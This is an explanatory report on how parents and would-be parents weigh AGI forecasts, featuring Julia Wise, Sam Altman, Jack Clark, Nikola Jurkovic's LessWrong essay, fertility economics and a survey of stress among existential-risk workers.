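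Mainstream advice has moved in the same direction without assuming that work will end. *Tips for parents*, a set of tip sheets from the Washington think tank Brookings, covers ten core skills for becoming a "resilient" learner and is meant for parents of children aged 10 to 14. In *What Should My Children Do?*, the economist Daniel Susskind says schools should put more effort into literacy, numeracy and social and emotional skills, and train attention as a skill. There is also an economic argument for being good with people. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* describes an emerging consensus that relationships will remain once machines can do everything else. The economist Alex Imas calls the jobs that might survive "the relational sector", because customers would be paying for contact with a human. If he is right, people would probably get those jobs through people they know.

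The case for manual skills is that they may stay useful for longer than office skills. The parent who wanted to leave the children money thought that building and repairing things, which takes both brains and dexterity, would keep its value longest. Another reader asked why this should still be true in ten years if AI changes everything, and noted that people 30 years ago probably expected machines to replace manual workers first. The reader thought children might as well learn such skills as hobbies, without counting on them for a job. Carpentry also gives children time away from technology, which might matter more than it used to.

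Susskind makes the fullest case for fluency with AI. He calls AI the calculator of the 21st century, and wants schools to teach and test children both with it and without it. The Irish Times' *What Should My Children Do? by Daniel Susskind* (2026) called his book optimistic and noted how heavily he relies on the calculator comparison. The comparison works well for a child who might stop practising arithmetic or essays because a machine does them. It is less helpful about jobs, because a calculator needs someone to decide what to calculate, whereas AGI could decide that too. AI products are also changing so fast that much of what an eight-year-old learns about using one in 2026 will probably be out of date by the time they apply for a job.

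The remaining option is to leave children assets. If labour loses most of its value, income will come mainly from property or from the state. Workers could no longer bargain by refusing to work, so people without property would depend on whatever the government decided to pay them. Yadav's worry about who would get the gains from automation concerned the same danger. But assets are valuable only while the law protects them, and a government that has to support millions of people without jobs might tax them heavily. Most families also can't save enough to support a child for life.

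The table compares these options in three futures. In the first, AI changes work over several decades. In the second, it takes over most work within a few years, and people survive. The third is a catastrophe, and much depends on whether anyone survives it.

| Advice | Slow change | Rapid automation | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character and relationships | Useful at work and outside it | Useful without a job, and perhaps for getting one of the few left | Makes the years before it better, and helps survivors cooperate |
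| Manual skills | A reliable living | A living until robots improve, then a hobby | Valuable to survivors |
| Fluency with AI | Probably raises pay | Useful for a few years at most | Little use |
| Savings and property | Pays for study or a home | Could matter more than anything else, if the law protects owners | Doubtful in a collapse |

Character does best because it is useful in every column, but that is partly because the advice is vague. Nearly every parent already wants a happy, curious child who gets on with people, and it isn't obvious how much parents can influence this. The advice is more useful when it includes what to give up. A family that takes it seriously might drop a third hour of exam coaching so that a child can put on a play with friends. In the slow future, the child could miss out on a place at a selective university as a result, but probably not on a decent career.

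Savings help in the first two futures, and in the second they would help most once a job no longer could. Manual skills also help in more than one future, and a child who enjoys them loses little by learning them. Fluency with AI has the narrowest use. It is probably also the easiest to pick up late, so a parent who shares Wise's worries about chatbots can wait a few years without much harm to a young child. Waiting is harder to defend for a seventeen-year-old about to look for work.

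A parent who is unsure which future is coming could reasonably combine a normal education, ordinary saving and a less pressured childhood, which is more or less what Wise does. If her expectations about AI proved wrong and progress stalled for 20 years, her children would still have their schooling.

### What to tell the children

Under the heading "What we say to them", Wise wrote "Not a lot." One daughter became interested in human extinction when she learned about the dinosaurs, and used to check the window for asteroids. The family has occasionally talked about AI risk, and a bit more about disease risk, but the children don't really grasp anything worse than the pandemic they lived through. Wise thinks they are more worried about climate change and panda habitats, because they hear more about those topics outside the family.

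Her older children do know something about the risk, though. To ask them whether they were glad to be alive, their parents had to raise the possibility that humans won't last much longer. The family's approach is closer to occasional questions and answers than to secrecy.

Other adults recommend saying more to children about AI, but they often have a different conversation in mind. In August 2026, PBS News suggested asking tweens how AI products work, why companies built them that way and how the products make them feel. A ten-year-old can use the answers right away. In *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI*, Bernard and McNall (2026) want schools and parents to help children feel at ease with the technology, yet they open with Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race. It is hard to see how a parent who believes that warning could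 share it and put a child at ease in the same conversation.

Karnal and Kreiter (2026), in *What We Tell Our Kids About AI*, worry about the opposite mistake, that people may become so consumed by what might go wrong with AI that they stop noticing what is starting to go right. Few parents are certain of doom, so a parent who talks only about doom is usually misrepresenting their own view.

The parent who acts as if utopia had arrived would tell children about the dangers, reasoning that children love scary stories. That may work for a six-year-old who can hear about a wicked robot and still go to sleep. But a scary fairy tale feels safe because the child knows it isn't true, and an older child will notice if a parent believes the story about AI. One new parent who replied to Wise said it was an open question how to protect a child's wellbeing while being honest that you think extinction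 is likely and close. Nobody appears to have studied what happens to children whose parents tell them this about AI.

Without such research, it seems sensible to consider what a child could do with the information. A seven-year-old can't make AI safer and has no important decisions that depend on a forecast, so volunteering a p(doom) would mostly give the child something to fear. One reader of Wise's essay worried that telling children there will be no jobs might also take away their motive to learn. If the slow forecasts are right, a child who stopped trying at ten would need the skills they hadn't learned.

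Saying little has become harder since 2024. Wise's children worried about pandas because they heard about them from other people. Shammas (2026) reported in *Parents confront a new fear* that by September 2026, warnings of human extinction from AI were reaching parents on the school run. Their children may soon hear the same from classmates, if they haven't already. A parent who has never mentioned the subject would then be correcting someone else's version of it. A short, true answer would probably do for a young child: some people who know a lot about AI are worried, others aren't, and many grown-ups are working on making it safe.

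A fifteen-year-old can look up the forecasts without help, and may soon have to decide whether to borrow money for a long degree. A parent's honest opinion is useful at that age, especially if the parent also mentions that serious forecasters disagree by twenty years.

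## Sam Altman and other lab leaders on parenthood

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, became a father in February 2025. Over the next six months he talked about his son in at least five interviews, usually while discussing the technology he expects to transform the boy's life. He later took questions on the subject for a 2026 documentary, *The AI Doc*. He expects many of the changes that worried the parents who replied to Wise, but he is much more cheerful about them.

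Altman made his best-known remark in January, shortly before his son was born. He said on Adam Grant's podcast, "My kid is never gonna grow up being smarter than AI", and that this would soon feel natural, according to NDTV's *My Child Is Never Going To Grow Up Being Smarter Than AI* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that he thought people would still value human ability, but not "raw, intellectual horsepower". He repeated the remark in June on the first episode of OpenAI's podcast. Ngo (2025), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says his kids will 'never be smarter than AI'*, reported that he thought his children would grow up more capable but that AI would always outsmart them. A month later he told the comedian Theo Von that children born a few years earlier had "a brief period of time" in which they could be smarter than AI. He said his son would never have such a period, in remarks quoted in Soap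 Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says his son probably won't attend college*.

Yudkowsky's guess about the last person employable in intellectual work rested on a similar idea, but Altman draws a happier conclusion. He may be right that children won't mind being less intelligent than AI, since they don't mind being slower than cars. But people don't need to outrun cars to earn a living or keep a government honest, whereas they have always needed their intelligence for both.

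Altman also told Von that his son probably wouldn't go to college, because education would feel very different in 18 years. On how parents should adapt, he said, "I actually think the kids will be fine, I'm worried about the parents", and pointed to the history of new technologies. Children do tend to pick up new tools faster than adults, which is a good reason to expect his son to use AI well, but it has little bearing on whether anyone will pay him to work or whether AI will be safe. Fortune (2025) noted that Altman agreed with almost all the doubts Von raised, though he offered a hopeful vision.

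Altman has been even more enthusiastic about fatherhood itself. In May he told Bloomberg that it had "totally rewired all of my priorities", as Ngo reported. In August he told Nikhil Kamath, co-founder of the Indian brokerage Zerodha, that having a child had seemed the most important, meaningful and fulfilling thing he could imagine doing (The Singju Post, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on How to Win When AI Changes Everything*, 2025). He said everyone he knew with a great career and a family was either very glad to have made time for children or thought them far more important than any work. He added that he didn't care if that feeling was only "a biological hack".

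This is some comfort to people who fear, as Habryka did, that having children will mean giving up their ambitions. But Altman was describing people whose careers had gone well despite parenthood, so we can't tell from their testimony how often parents' careers don't go well.

### The red button

On stage in April 2025, Chris Anderson, who runs the TED conferences, described to Altman a box with a red button. Pressing it would probably give Altman's son "the most unbelievable life", but there was a 10% chance that it would destroy him. According to the Singju Post's transcript, Altman said he wouldn't press a literal button and didn't feel he was doing so with his work. He said that having a child had made time away from home feel like a huge sacrifice, and that he thought more about his son's future in particular. But he said he "didn't need a kid" to make him care about not destroying the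 world.

Anderson's figure is the bottom of the range Axios gives for Dario Amodei's p(doom), and half of Elon Musk's. Altman didn't give his own number or explain why his work was different from pressing the button.

He may think the risk is much lower than 10%. His other remarks that day suggest a second reason. He told Anderson that advanced AI "is going to happen" and compared it to a discovery in fundamental physics that the world now knows about. If he is right, somebody will press the button whatever Altman does, and the most he can do for his son is make the result safer.

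Anderson answered by citing another speaker, Tristan Harris, who had argued that the belief that AI is inevitable is itself dangerous because companies that share it will race each other. Altman replied that companies often delay or withhold products, and that he thought all of the AI efforts cared a lot about safety. His reply answers a charge of carelessness better than it answers Harris's argument, because a company can delay a product until it works properly and still be racing its competitors.

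Altman's refusal to press the button doesn't imply that couples should avoid having children when the risk is 10%, because his son is already alive and a child who hasn't been conceived has no life to lose. Anderson's question is therefore more relevant to whether to build AI than to whether to have a baby.

### Would AGI lead to larger families?

When Kamath pointed out that people are having fewer children, Altman said he hoped that creating family and community would become "far more important" after AGI. He called it "a real problem for society" that both had been declining, and said he wasn't sure why. He thought they were two of the things that make people happiest, and hoped people with more time and abundance would turn back to them. A few weeks earlier, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, he had told Von that he expected deeply human experiences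 and connections to become the most valued things in a future full of science-fiction technology.

Altman was expressing a hope, not forecasting a baby boom. Forecasting one would require assuming that AGI will give ordinary people money and free time, that they will spend both on whatever makes them happiest, and that they aren't having children now because they lack money or time.

Rob Wiblin, who presents a podcast with Luisa Rodriguez that is popular in EA, doubts that the last assumption holds for money. They recorded a conversation about parenting in September 2025, when he was already a father and she was six months pregnant. Wiblin pointed out that fertility tends to fall as countries get richer. In countries such as Britain and the United States, high earners used to have fewer children than low earners, and now have about the same number. Only the top few per cent of earners sometimes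 have slightly more. He added that people in the eighteenth century were much poorer and had about three times as many children.

The eighteenth-century comparison is weak, because couples then had no reliable contraception. The modern figures are harder to dismiss, but they mostly describe people who earn their money by working. A pay rise makes a child easier to afford, but it also increases the wages a parent loses for each hour away from work. If the two effects roughly cancel out, richer people would have about as many children as poorer ones, even if extra money alone would lead people to have more. People might receive income from AGI whether or not they worked, so it could make children more affordable without increasing the wages parents lose by taking time off.

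Child benefits are a closer comparison, since parents get them without working longer hours. Wiblin, who said he was no expert on this, thought that countries could raise fertility by 0.2 or 0.3 children per woman by spending a couple of per cent of GDP, and that almost none had managed much more. A country at 1.5 would reach 1.7 or 1.8, still below the 2.1 that keeps a population stable. Such policies are expensive because governments also pay for children people would have had anyway. Raising fertility from 1.5 to 1.6 means paying for sixteen children to get one extra. Wiblin thought that spending over 10% of GDP could raise births substantially, and a government made rich by AGI might afford that. But voters would have to want the money spent on parents, and a basic income paid to everyone would help people travel or retire early as much as it helped them have children.

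The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, suspects that by 2040, when today's five-year-olds will be about 19, an income of $30,000 or even $10,000 will buy much more than $100,000 does now (Fortune, 2026). But a family's largest costs may not fall with the price of manufactured goods, because AI can't make more land near good schools and parents who want a human to look after their baby will still have to pay one.

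Altman is less sure about prices than Khosla. He told Kamath that AGI should eventually make things cheaper, but that the short term could be "weird" because computing power might become so valuable that capital would be in great demand. He had recently asked someone at dinner whether interest rates should be minus 2% or 25%, and neither of them was sure. A couple in their mid-thirties who want children need to have them in the short term, and with interest rates at 25% they could hardly borrow to buy a family home.

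Free time looks more promising than money, because Wiblin thinks time is a large part of the explanation. In his view, looking after a child to a given standard has become easier, but the things people can do instead have improved much faster, especially online. AGI would presumably keep improving these alternatives. Someone who stops working would have forty more hours a week for a child, but also for games, travel and company designed to suit them.

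Parents have also come to expect more of themselves. Wiblin thinks playing with a child for hours is a modern ideal, and that in the eighteenth century children mostly played with each other. He once asked people on Twitter about hiring a "supernanny" who was better than the parent at playing with the child, and more fun. About half thought this was good parenting and half thought it was bad. If people feel the same way about machines, many parents won't accept the free time an AI nanny could give them. Altman told Kamath that people's desire to compete for status seems "pretty limitless". Parents who no longer compete at work could compete over how much attention each child gets, which would favour smaller families.

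A third obstacle is that fewer young adults have a partner in the first place. Wiblin said that the share of people aged 25 to 35 in the European Union who are in relationships has fallen from 67% in 1990 to 53.5% now. If that share returned to its 1990 level and the additional couples had children at the same rate as the others, fertility would rise from 1.5 to nearly 1.9, a bigger increase than he expects from child benefits. More free time might help people meet, but Wiblin suspects that time spent on phones and the internet is part of what keeps them apart, and AI could easily add to it.

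Many people also want children less than they used to. In 1993, 61% of young Americans said having children was an important part of a flourishing life, according to a figure Wiblin took from the *Financial Times*. The share is now 26%. AGI would most help couples who want another child but lack the money or time to raise one. Altman's hope is reasonable for them, but on Wiblin's evidence there are too few of them to reverse the decline.

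### Do births matter if machines do the work?

In December 2021 Musk, who then had six children, said at a *Wall Street Journal* event that the falling birth rate was "one of the biggest risks to civilization", and that civilisation was "going to crumble" if people didn't have more children (Hou, 2021). That warning fits poorly with his later prediction that digital superintelligence will arrive around 2029 or 2030, when a baby born the week he spoke would be about eight and too young to support the economy.

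A member of the EA Forum gave a fuller version of the worry in 2022. World population might start falling as early as 2070. New ideas come from people and are getting harder to find, so a shrinking population might stop producing enough of them for the economy to grow. Humanity could then be stuck with technology powerful enough to destroy it and no way to develop better protection. The member acknowledged that this depends partly on AI timelines.

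One reply was that only a tiny fraction of people ever get the chance to work on new ideas. If the population halved while the share with the necessary education tripled, there would be one and a half times as many innovators. Another commenter thought a population's age mattered as well as its size, because young societies are more open to new ideas and taking risks. On that view, children born now are especially valuable if innovation matters more this century than later.

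Wiblin finds falling fertility interesting but says he doesn't worry about it "at all". He expects AI to replace humans in the labour market over the coming decades, so he doesn't foresee a period when the economy will need more people. He thinks it is a serious question for people who expect AI to be "a bust". At a fertility rate of 1.5, each generation is about a quarter smaller than the one before, and at a rate of 1 it is half the size, which leaves fewer workers to pay for more pensioners.

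Whether he is right depends on when AGI arrives, though the exact year matters less than it does for a career plan. Babies born this year won't join the workforce in large numbers until the late 2040s, so a shortage of births today can do little to hurt production before then. If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, machines will have taken over the work long before that. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts think it more likely than not that AGI won't exist by 2050. A government that believed them would be rash to rely on AI to sustain its pension system.

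Wiblin's answer also covers only what people contribute to an economy. Altman complained that people are missing out on something that would make them happy, and a robot workforce wouldn't change that. Another commenter on the EA Forum cared about the child's experience of the world, apart from anything the child might achieve. That reason for having children gets stronger if AGI goes well and life becomes much better, even though nobody needs their labour. If AGI goes badly, more people would be harmed in a larger population.

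### What Jack Clark wants for his children

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has talked at length about his children, and he has talked about catastrophe more bluntly than Altman has. He spoke with the economist Tyler Cowen in March 2025 for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*. Clark said he was annoyed that he couldn't yet buy an AI teddy bear for his child, who was almost two. He wanted a toy bunny that could occasionally talk to the child while he made dinner or put the dishes away.

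Cowen asked Clark what he would do if the child preferred the bunny to friends and wanted to stay at home. Clark said he would arrange more time with friends but keep the bunny, because it would only get smarter, and a child who lost it might "do something really strange with smart AI friends in the future". Wise feared the same kind of attachment and decided to keep her children away from chatbots for now. Neither Clark nor Wise has much evidence about how such a toy affects a toddler. Clark's plan depends on rationing the toy, as his family rations television, but Cowen pointed out that children are good at asking for more.

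A year later the journalist Derek Thompson asked Clark how he could work on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and then go home and raise children whose futures it might ruin. In the excerpt that accompanies *Anthropic Thinks AI Might Destroy the Economy. It's Building It Anyway* (Thompson, 2026), Clark says he thinks about this a lot. He encourages his children to read, play and explore, because he believes getting through any period of change takes curiosity and a sense of self that doesn't depend too much on the outside world. He says that as a boy he researched ant colonies and black holes for fun, without aiming to become the world's best physicist.

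This is good advice, and similar to Wise's, but it mostly addresses how his children should cope with the change, and Thompson had also asked how it felt to cause it. Clark's own career offers some support for the advice. In his May 2026 Oxford lecture, printed in *Import AI 458* (Clark 2026), he says ten years of writing a newsletter about AI research as a hobby gave him something distinctive to give an AI system. The system read a few hundred papers and made 20 graphs in the style he had developed, some of them about work he had never seen.

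According to the lecture, Anthropic now hires young people who grew up with language models. It also values very experienced people more than before, because it can carry out more of the projects they imagine. AI has also changed how many people Clark expects some teams to hire. A curious child who reads a lot might do well in such a company, but curiosity alone won't give a 22-year-old the ten years of practice that made Clark's experiment work.

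Clark had been on paternity leave from November 2025 until late February, and returned to find that some colleagues no longer wrote any code themselves. He told the Oxford audience that there are plausible scenarios in which "AI could kill every single person on the planet". He thought an AI able to develop its own successor could arrive within two years, possibly sooner. By the end of those two years, a child born when his leave began would be about two and a half. He said slowing development would probably be good if the world could coordinate it, but that without coordination, companies and countries would keep competing at "breakneck speed".

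The same issue of Clark's newsletter ends with his short story about a dying girl. Her parents leave her in suspended sleep until machines have learned how to cure her, and years later they find her awake and laughing at how old they look. Clark lists the love that comes with becoming a parent among the story's inspirations. The story is probably the clearest expression of what he hopes AI could do for a child. But even if AI saved every child who would otherwise have died, that alone would not justify Anderson's 10% risk in a rich country, where only about one child in a hundred dies before 18. Justifying such a risk would require much longer or better lives for nearly everyone.

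### Reasons to reassure

People who sell AI make more money if parents feel relaxed about it. Anderson told Altman that OpenAI's move towards becoming for-profit would make him "fabulously wealthy", though Anderson didn't think money drove him. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told OpenAI's own podcast he had used ChatGPT "constantly" in his son's first few weeks and didn't know how he would have managed without it. He may well have meant it, but he was also advertising his company's product.

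Clark told Cowen a similar story that was less flattering to Anthropic, and so probably more believable. When his baby bumps its head, he asks Claude for reassurance while he dials the advice nurse. He added that he didn't think Anthropic's terms fully permitted this, and that the company didn't recommend it because of the liability.

AI companies may also benefit from sounding worried. In *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, Thompson (2026) told Clark that it was unusual for a company to say that its success might put tens of millions of people out of work and carried a "non-zero chance" of ending the human race. Clark replied that people had lost trust in the technology industry because it promised that social media would do only good, and that it would be negligent not to mention the dangers of AI. This is a reasonable defence of the warnings, but they can also make a product sound powerful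 and its maker sound responsible, and they don't seem to have hurt sales. Anthropic's annual recurring revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $20 billion between December 2025 and March 2026.

It is hard to believe that lab leaders with children privately expect certain doom and are lying about it for money. But some people who expect a great deal of danger have children anyway, like the former Machine Intelligence Research Institute employee who answered Yoreth. A lab leader's baby is therefore weak evidence of the leader's p(doom), and even weaker evidence of whether that estimate is right. People who have spent years building something also have strong motives to believe it will turn out well, and having a child probably adds another.

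The lab leaders' decisions to have children are also weaker evidence about jobs than about extinction. An AI that killed everyone would kill their children too, but unemployment would affect their families very differently from most others. The head of an AI company can leave his son enough money never to need a salary, so he could sincerely believe that the boy will be fine without one, even if the same belief would be wrong for most other people's children.

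## "Mourning a life without AI": grief, protectiveness and the pull of a worried community

Altman is cheerful about the world his son will grow up in. Nikola Jurkovic also expects AI to transform the world, but he thinks it will keep him from having the family he hoped for. Jurkovic has worked at METR, where he co-authored *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which rates AI models by how long people take to do tasks that the models complete half the time.

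In November 2025 Jurkovic posted *Mourning a life without AI* on LessWrong. He begins by saying that he will probably never replace his only pair of winter boots, because he lives somewhere fairly warm and doubts that the world as we know it will last another ten years. He thinks AGI will probably arrive this decade and that AI will more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years.

If people survive, Jurkovic expects a world so different that ordinary plans stop making sense. Most people plan to study, work, have children and retire, but he thinks that whichever stage they are at now, they probably won't reach the next one in a world like today's. A retired person might love the chance to be young again, but a teenager may be preparing for a career that won't exist by the time she leaves college. Jurkovic himself had hoped to raise a family in a world like this one.

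He also calls himself extremely lucky. He sees some chance of living for billions of years in a utopia, which makes his life expectancy enormous. Even so, he would be very scared to press a button that gave him a 60% chance of death and a 15% chance of utopia. One commenter compared this to refusing to stake your only billion dollars on a coin flip that could win you two billion more. People can also grieve for what they lose even when they expect to gain on average, just as an emigrant can miss home while being sure that leaving was right.

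Jurkovic has changed his AGI forecast twice since the essay. About a year before it, in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, his median date for AGI was the end of 2027. In February 2026 he added a note moving this to the end of 2029, because his predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish. On 17 November he moved it back to about the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. A child conceived in the month of the essay would be about four months old now and about sixteen months old at the end of 2027.

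### "Won't get to" or "don't want to"

Jurkovic's newsletter was subtitled "I won't get to raise a family because of AGI". One commenter, who works in AI, thought it should say "I don't want to" instead. She gave him a more than 90% chance of being able to raise biological children to adulthood in a fairly normal way if he wanted to and tried. She wrote that his own parents had raised him for a world very unlike theirs, and that people had always started families out of love, curiosity, custom or a drive to reproduce, rather than confidence about the future.

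Jurkovic answered that by "having a family" he meant raising children from birth to about 18, and that AI would literally stop him if it killed everyone within the next 19 years or so. If the phrase meant only raising a baby to its first birthday, he agreed that probably nothing would stop him, since he put the chance of doom in the next two years below 20%.

They soon found that they disagreed about much more than the phrase. He put the chance of superintelligence in their lifetimes at about 85% and his p(doom) at about two-thirds. Her very rough estimates were a 1% chance of superintelligence within 20 years and a 5% chance that it would kill everyone within a century of its creation. Multiplied together, her estimates imply at most a 1 in 2,000 chance that superintelligence would kill his children before they grew up, while he thought this more likely than not. Their estimates were a thousand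 times apart, so they would have disagreed about his future however they defined a family.

One reader complained that she should have given her numbers at the start, and compared her to someone in medieval Norway who tells a man worried about the plague that his parents had worries too, and later turns out not to believe in the plague. The complaint was a little unfair, because her first comment did say she thought him very overconfident about both superintelligence and the risk. But reassurance about change in general doesn't help someone who is afraid of dying.

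She later added that even on his figures he had a 15% chance of raising children to adulthood, so trying wasn't completely hopeless. That seems too low, because it appears to be the chance that superintelligence never arrives in their lifetimes, and people might also survive its arrival. A p(doom) of two-thirds leaves his children at least a one-in-three chance of surviving AI, somewhat worse than the odds most children faced before modern medicine.

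Another reader defended Jurkovic's wording, arguing that if a couple's genes make it likely that any child of theirs will die at age three, they can reasonably say they can't have biological children, even though they could conceive.

The wording matters because someone who can't have a family has suffered a loss and has nothing left to decide. Jurkovic's own figures better fit someone who could try, at odds of one in three, and who might decide differently next year. Few people would blame him for refusing those odds.

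He also doesn't seem to have been close to having children. When relatives ask, he tells them that by the time he would have had kids, people may be growing them in vats. A commenter pointed out that it takes only ten months to make a child, and someone replied that it takes a man much longer because he has to find a partner first.

### Loving a child you can't protect

One commenter looked forward to becoming a parent but wanted to wait until after the singularity. They thought having a baby would probably bring out strong protective drives, and they didn't want to feel helpless to defend it from a misaligned superintelligence. A baby would also make it harder to do the little they could to prevent everyone's death.

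This was a prediction, but a LessWrong curator who replied to Julia Wise's essay described something similar from experience. The curator, whose daughter was three months old, very strongly wanted to give her a good world to live in but felt unable to ensure it, and called this "a psychological weight I didn't anticipate". The comment doesn't suggest any regret about having her.

Parents can have these fears and still be glad they had children. The parent of a two-year-old told Jurkovic that they feared their son might have to merge with machines to compete, but that if the world ended tomorrow they would still have loved their two years with him. Another commenter wrote that if humanity is going to lose to AI, they would prefer to face it with "one more child I love". That commenter had no children because they were busy and couldn't afford much childcare, but would strongly consider having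 one if they had a million dollars.

People deciding whether to have children are entitled to consider their own future anguish. But it is hard to weigh in advance, because someone without children can probably imagine the fear more easily than the attachment that comes with it. All parents face some dangers they cannot prevent, such as leukaemia, but most can forget about them for weeks at a time. That is harder for a parent who works on AI risk every day.

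One antinatalist asked readers to imagine the anguish of a child who learns that its parents never expected it to drive a car or have a first kiss, and who feels that someone has played a cruel joke on it. One person replied that they would want their parents to have created them even knowing they would die at ten. Another thought that children who are angry about the state of the world mostly don't blame their parents for having them. They added that a child who dies along with everyone else gets no less time than other children born that day, which might at least spare it some envy.

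Partners may not share the worry equally. Someone else who replied to Wise wanted children with their girlfriend but generally avoided mentioning AI around her, because a podcast about it had made her very anxious. This is kind, but it could leave them deciding whether to have a child when only one of them has thought much about the risk.

### Deciding first and finding reasons afterwards

If drives and customs explain why people have children, as Jurkovic's critic thought, they may also explain why others don't. Someone who had already decided against having children could then give a forecast of doom as a respectable reason.

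Jurkovic's essay gives some grounds for this suspicion. If AI kills everyone, he can't raise children. If all goes well, he thinks he could probably live out family life in an ultra-realistic simulation, but he doesn't want to. He would consider it a crime to make simulated children who can feel live in a world much worse than the one outside, and he wouldn't be very excited about raising ones who can't. He concludes that he doesn't expect to have kids "in this world or the next". A commenter asked why he couldn't wait for utopia and raise real children there, since they would probably adapt to it better than he would.

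Jurkovic reaches the same answer in every future, perhaps because he wants to raise a family in the world he knows and watch his children discover it from scratch, and he thinks AGI will end that world whether or not people survive. This is a more charitable explanation than the natural suspicion that his forecast didn't decide the matter. On this reading, his critic was right that the decision rests on what he wants, but AI is still taking that away, as Jurkovic said.

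In June 2026 Luisa Rodriguez recorded an episode for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in EA, with Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org. She said she tells herself that she wants to work harder purely for impact, but on reflection part of her wants people to admire her. Greenberg thinks people have dozens of drives like this, and that their principles act alongside these drives without overriding them. Someone who decides against having children for the sake of their work may have equally mixed motives, especially in a circle where people respect sacrifice.

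A reason can be good even when the motives behind it are mixed. Parents have mixed motives too, since those who say a child was worth it have a strong incentive to believe so. It may help to ask what would change the decision. The commenter who wanted a million dollars for childcare could answer that, and someone who can't may be relying on the forecast less than they think.

### Whether despair is catching

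People also pick up reasons from their friends, and among worried people, refusing to have children could come to seem simply realistic. A commenter on *The other side of the tidal wave*, another LessWrong post about the changes AI may bring, was wary of the alignment community becoming "temperamentally pessimistic" in a way that affects its judgements, and considered the post a fairly typical example. Another commenter thought people were too calm, and that they would be far less calm about a smaller change that felt close, such as having to move to New York City.

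Several people told Jurkovic he was overconfident, so the replies don't read like an echo chamber. But when one critic gave a figure of 1%, a reader responded, "OMG, someone on LW with longer timelines than me", which suggests that people with long timelines don't often speak up on LessWrong.

Another reader's attempt to correct Jurkovic shows how much room there is for mood to affect the numbers. The reader multiplied four upper limits:

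- a 75% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2035 on current trends
- an 80% chance that nothing seriously disrupts its development
- a 90% chance that nobody solves alignment in time
- a 90% chance that an unaligned superintelligence leaves nobody alive

The result is just under 49%. But the reader was highly uncertain about these values and preferred something closer to 50% for each step, which would give about 6%. Someone might well make a different decision about children with a p(doom) of 6% than with one of 49%, and the same person could move between the two by feeling more hopeful at each step.

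Worry that spreads from person to person is hard to tell apart from worry based on shared evidence, though. Jurkovic and the AI Futures Project both brought their forecast dates forward in November 2026, and gave METR's report on Anthropic as a main reason. In February, Jurkovic had moved his date later by two years when the evidence pointed that way, which he probably wouldn't have done if he were only expressing a mood.

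Calm can spread in the same way. One EA Forum member, alarmed by a METR report, described feeling very alone as the Premier League started another season and people sat beside them in synagogue as normal. The member thought most people respond less to evidence than to each other, so when nobody else acts alarmed, they conclude that things are probably fine. If so, the same pressure acts on worried and unworried people, and we can't use it to judge which of them are right.

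### Asparouhova on movements and helplessness

In *Cultivating agency*, Nadia Asparouhova, who writes about technology and online communities, describes how movements put people off having children. She finds the philosophical arguments for antinatalism intriguing, but is bothered by a newer version that people absorb from a movement without weighing it against their own moral views. Her examples are the climate, EA and AI risk movements. None officially opposes having children, and parts of EA favour it, but she thinks all three tend to present children as either a drain on resources or future victims.

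She rejects pessimism as the explanation because the American New Right believes the country is in decline and still wants more babies. She also rejects a focus on the individual, because EA is about everyone's welfare. She concludes that the main difference is agency, the belief that people can influence what happens to them. People who believe humans can solve the world's problems see children as future problem-solvers, while people who feel helpless are terrified of bringing children into the world. She wants adults to teach children agency, for instance through programming or games such as Minecraft.

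Asparouhova's account fits the commenter who dreaded being helpless, but it doesn't fit Jurkovic very well. When a reader suggested trying to improve the odds on his imaginary button, he replied that he would devote his life to it if he could, adding "Which is what we're doing!" In later comments, he gives a sane global agreement on AI a better than 20% chance and calls it "really tractable to make more likely". He urges people to think of living in the San Francisco Bay Area or Washington in 2027 and 2028 as a long work trip, so they can have more influence on what happens. Jurkovic sees a lot he can do, and doing it leaves little room for a baby. Habryka and Kokotajlo also hesitated about children partly because they thought their work could make a difference.

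In a footnote, Asparouhova allows that people worried about AGI may believe in their own agency but not in that of future generations. If timelines are short, however, that doubt reflects the dates more than their attitude. Jurkovic now thinks the median date for superintelligence could be early 2028 if nobody slows it down, and a baby born in 2027 would be too young to help by then.

Traditional ideas about family could also explain the contrast she draws, without any difference in agency. The movements she describes as favouring children want a return to older ways of life, and she notes that religions have persuaded people to have children for centuries. People who don't much want children may also be more likely to join a movement like EA.

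### Fear that fits the facts

A fear picked up from other people may still be justified, just as people often learn of a fire by hearing others shout. Calling despair a mood therefore doesn't show that it is mistaken. Rodriguez asked Greenberg how much anxiety would be proportionate to the problem. Greenberg agreed that a standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy, weighing the evidence for and against a frightening thought, is little use to people who have already done this and concluded that the danger is real.

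But Greenberg thought a justified fear could still be unhelpful. According to Rodriguez's summary of the episode, he argued that fear prepares people for short bursts of urgent action, and that constant fear harms their health and judgement. He asked her to imagine a dial that controlled her fear. She said she would turn it way down, though not to zero.

A person deciding about children can make a similar separation. Their p(doom) belongs in the decision, but they can consider it without feeling terrified. If their main objection is that they would be too frightened to enjoy a child, they might seek help with the fear before ruling out having one.

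Greenberg added that earlier generations had good reason to fear the Nazis and nuclear war, and that many people still managed to act. Wise's essay mentions a friend whose parents asked their priest in the 1980s whether it was all right to have a child given the risk of nuclear war, and the priest said yes. One of her readers suspected that if priests had said no, there would have been a baby boom in the 1990s instead. But some of those couples would have been too old by then, and the friend wouldn't have existed.

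### How people who work on these risks are coping

Before the episode, Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and other causes popular in EA. The number of people who answered each question ranged from 60 to 110, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Most respondents were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. The median respondent reported having experienced six of the difficulties listed in the survey.

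| Difficulty | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (feeling like a fraud) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

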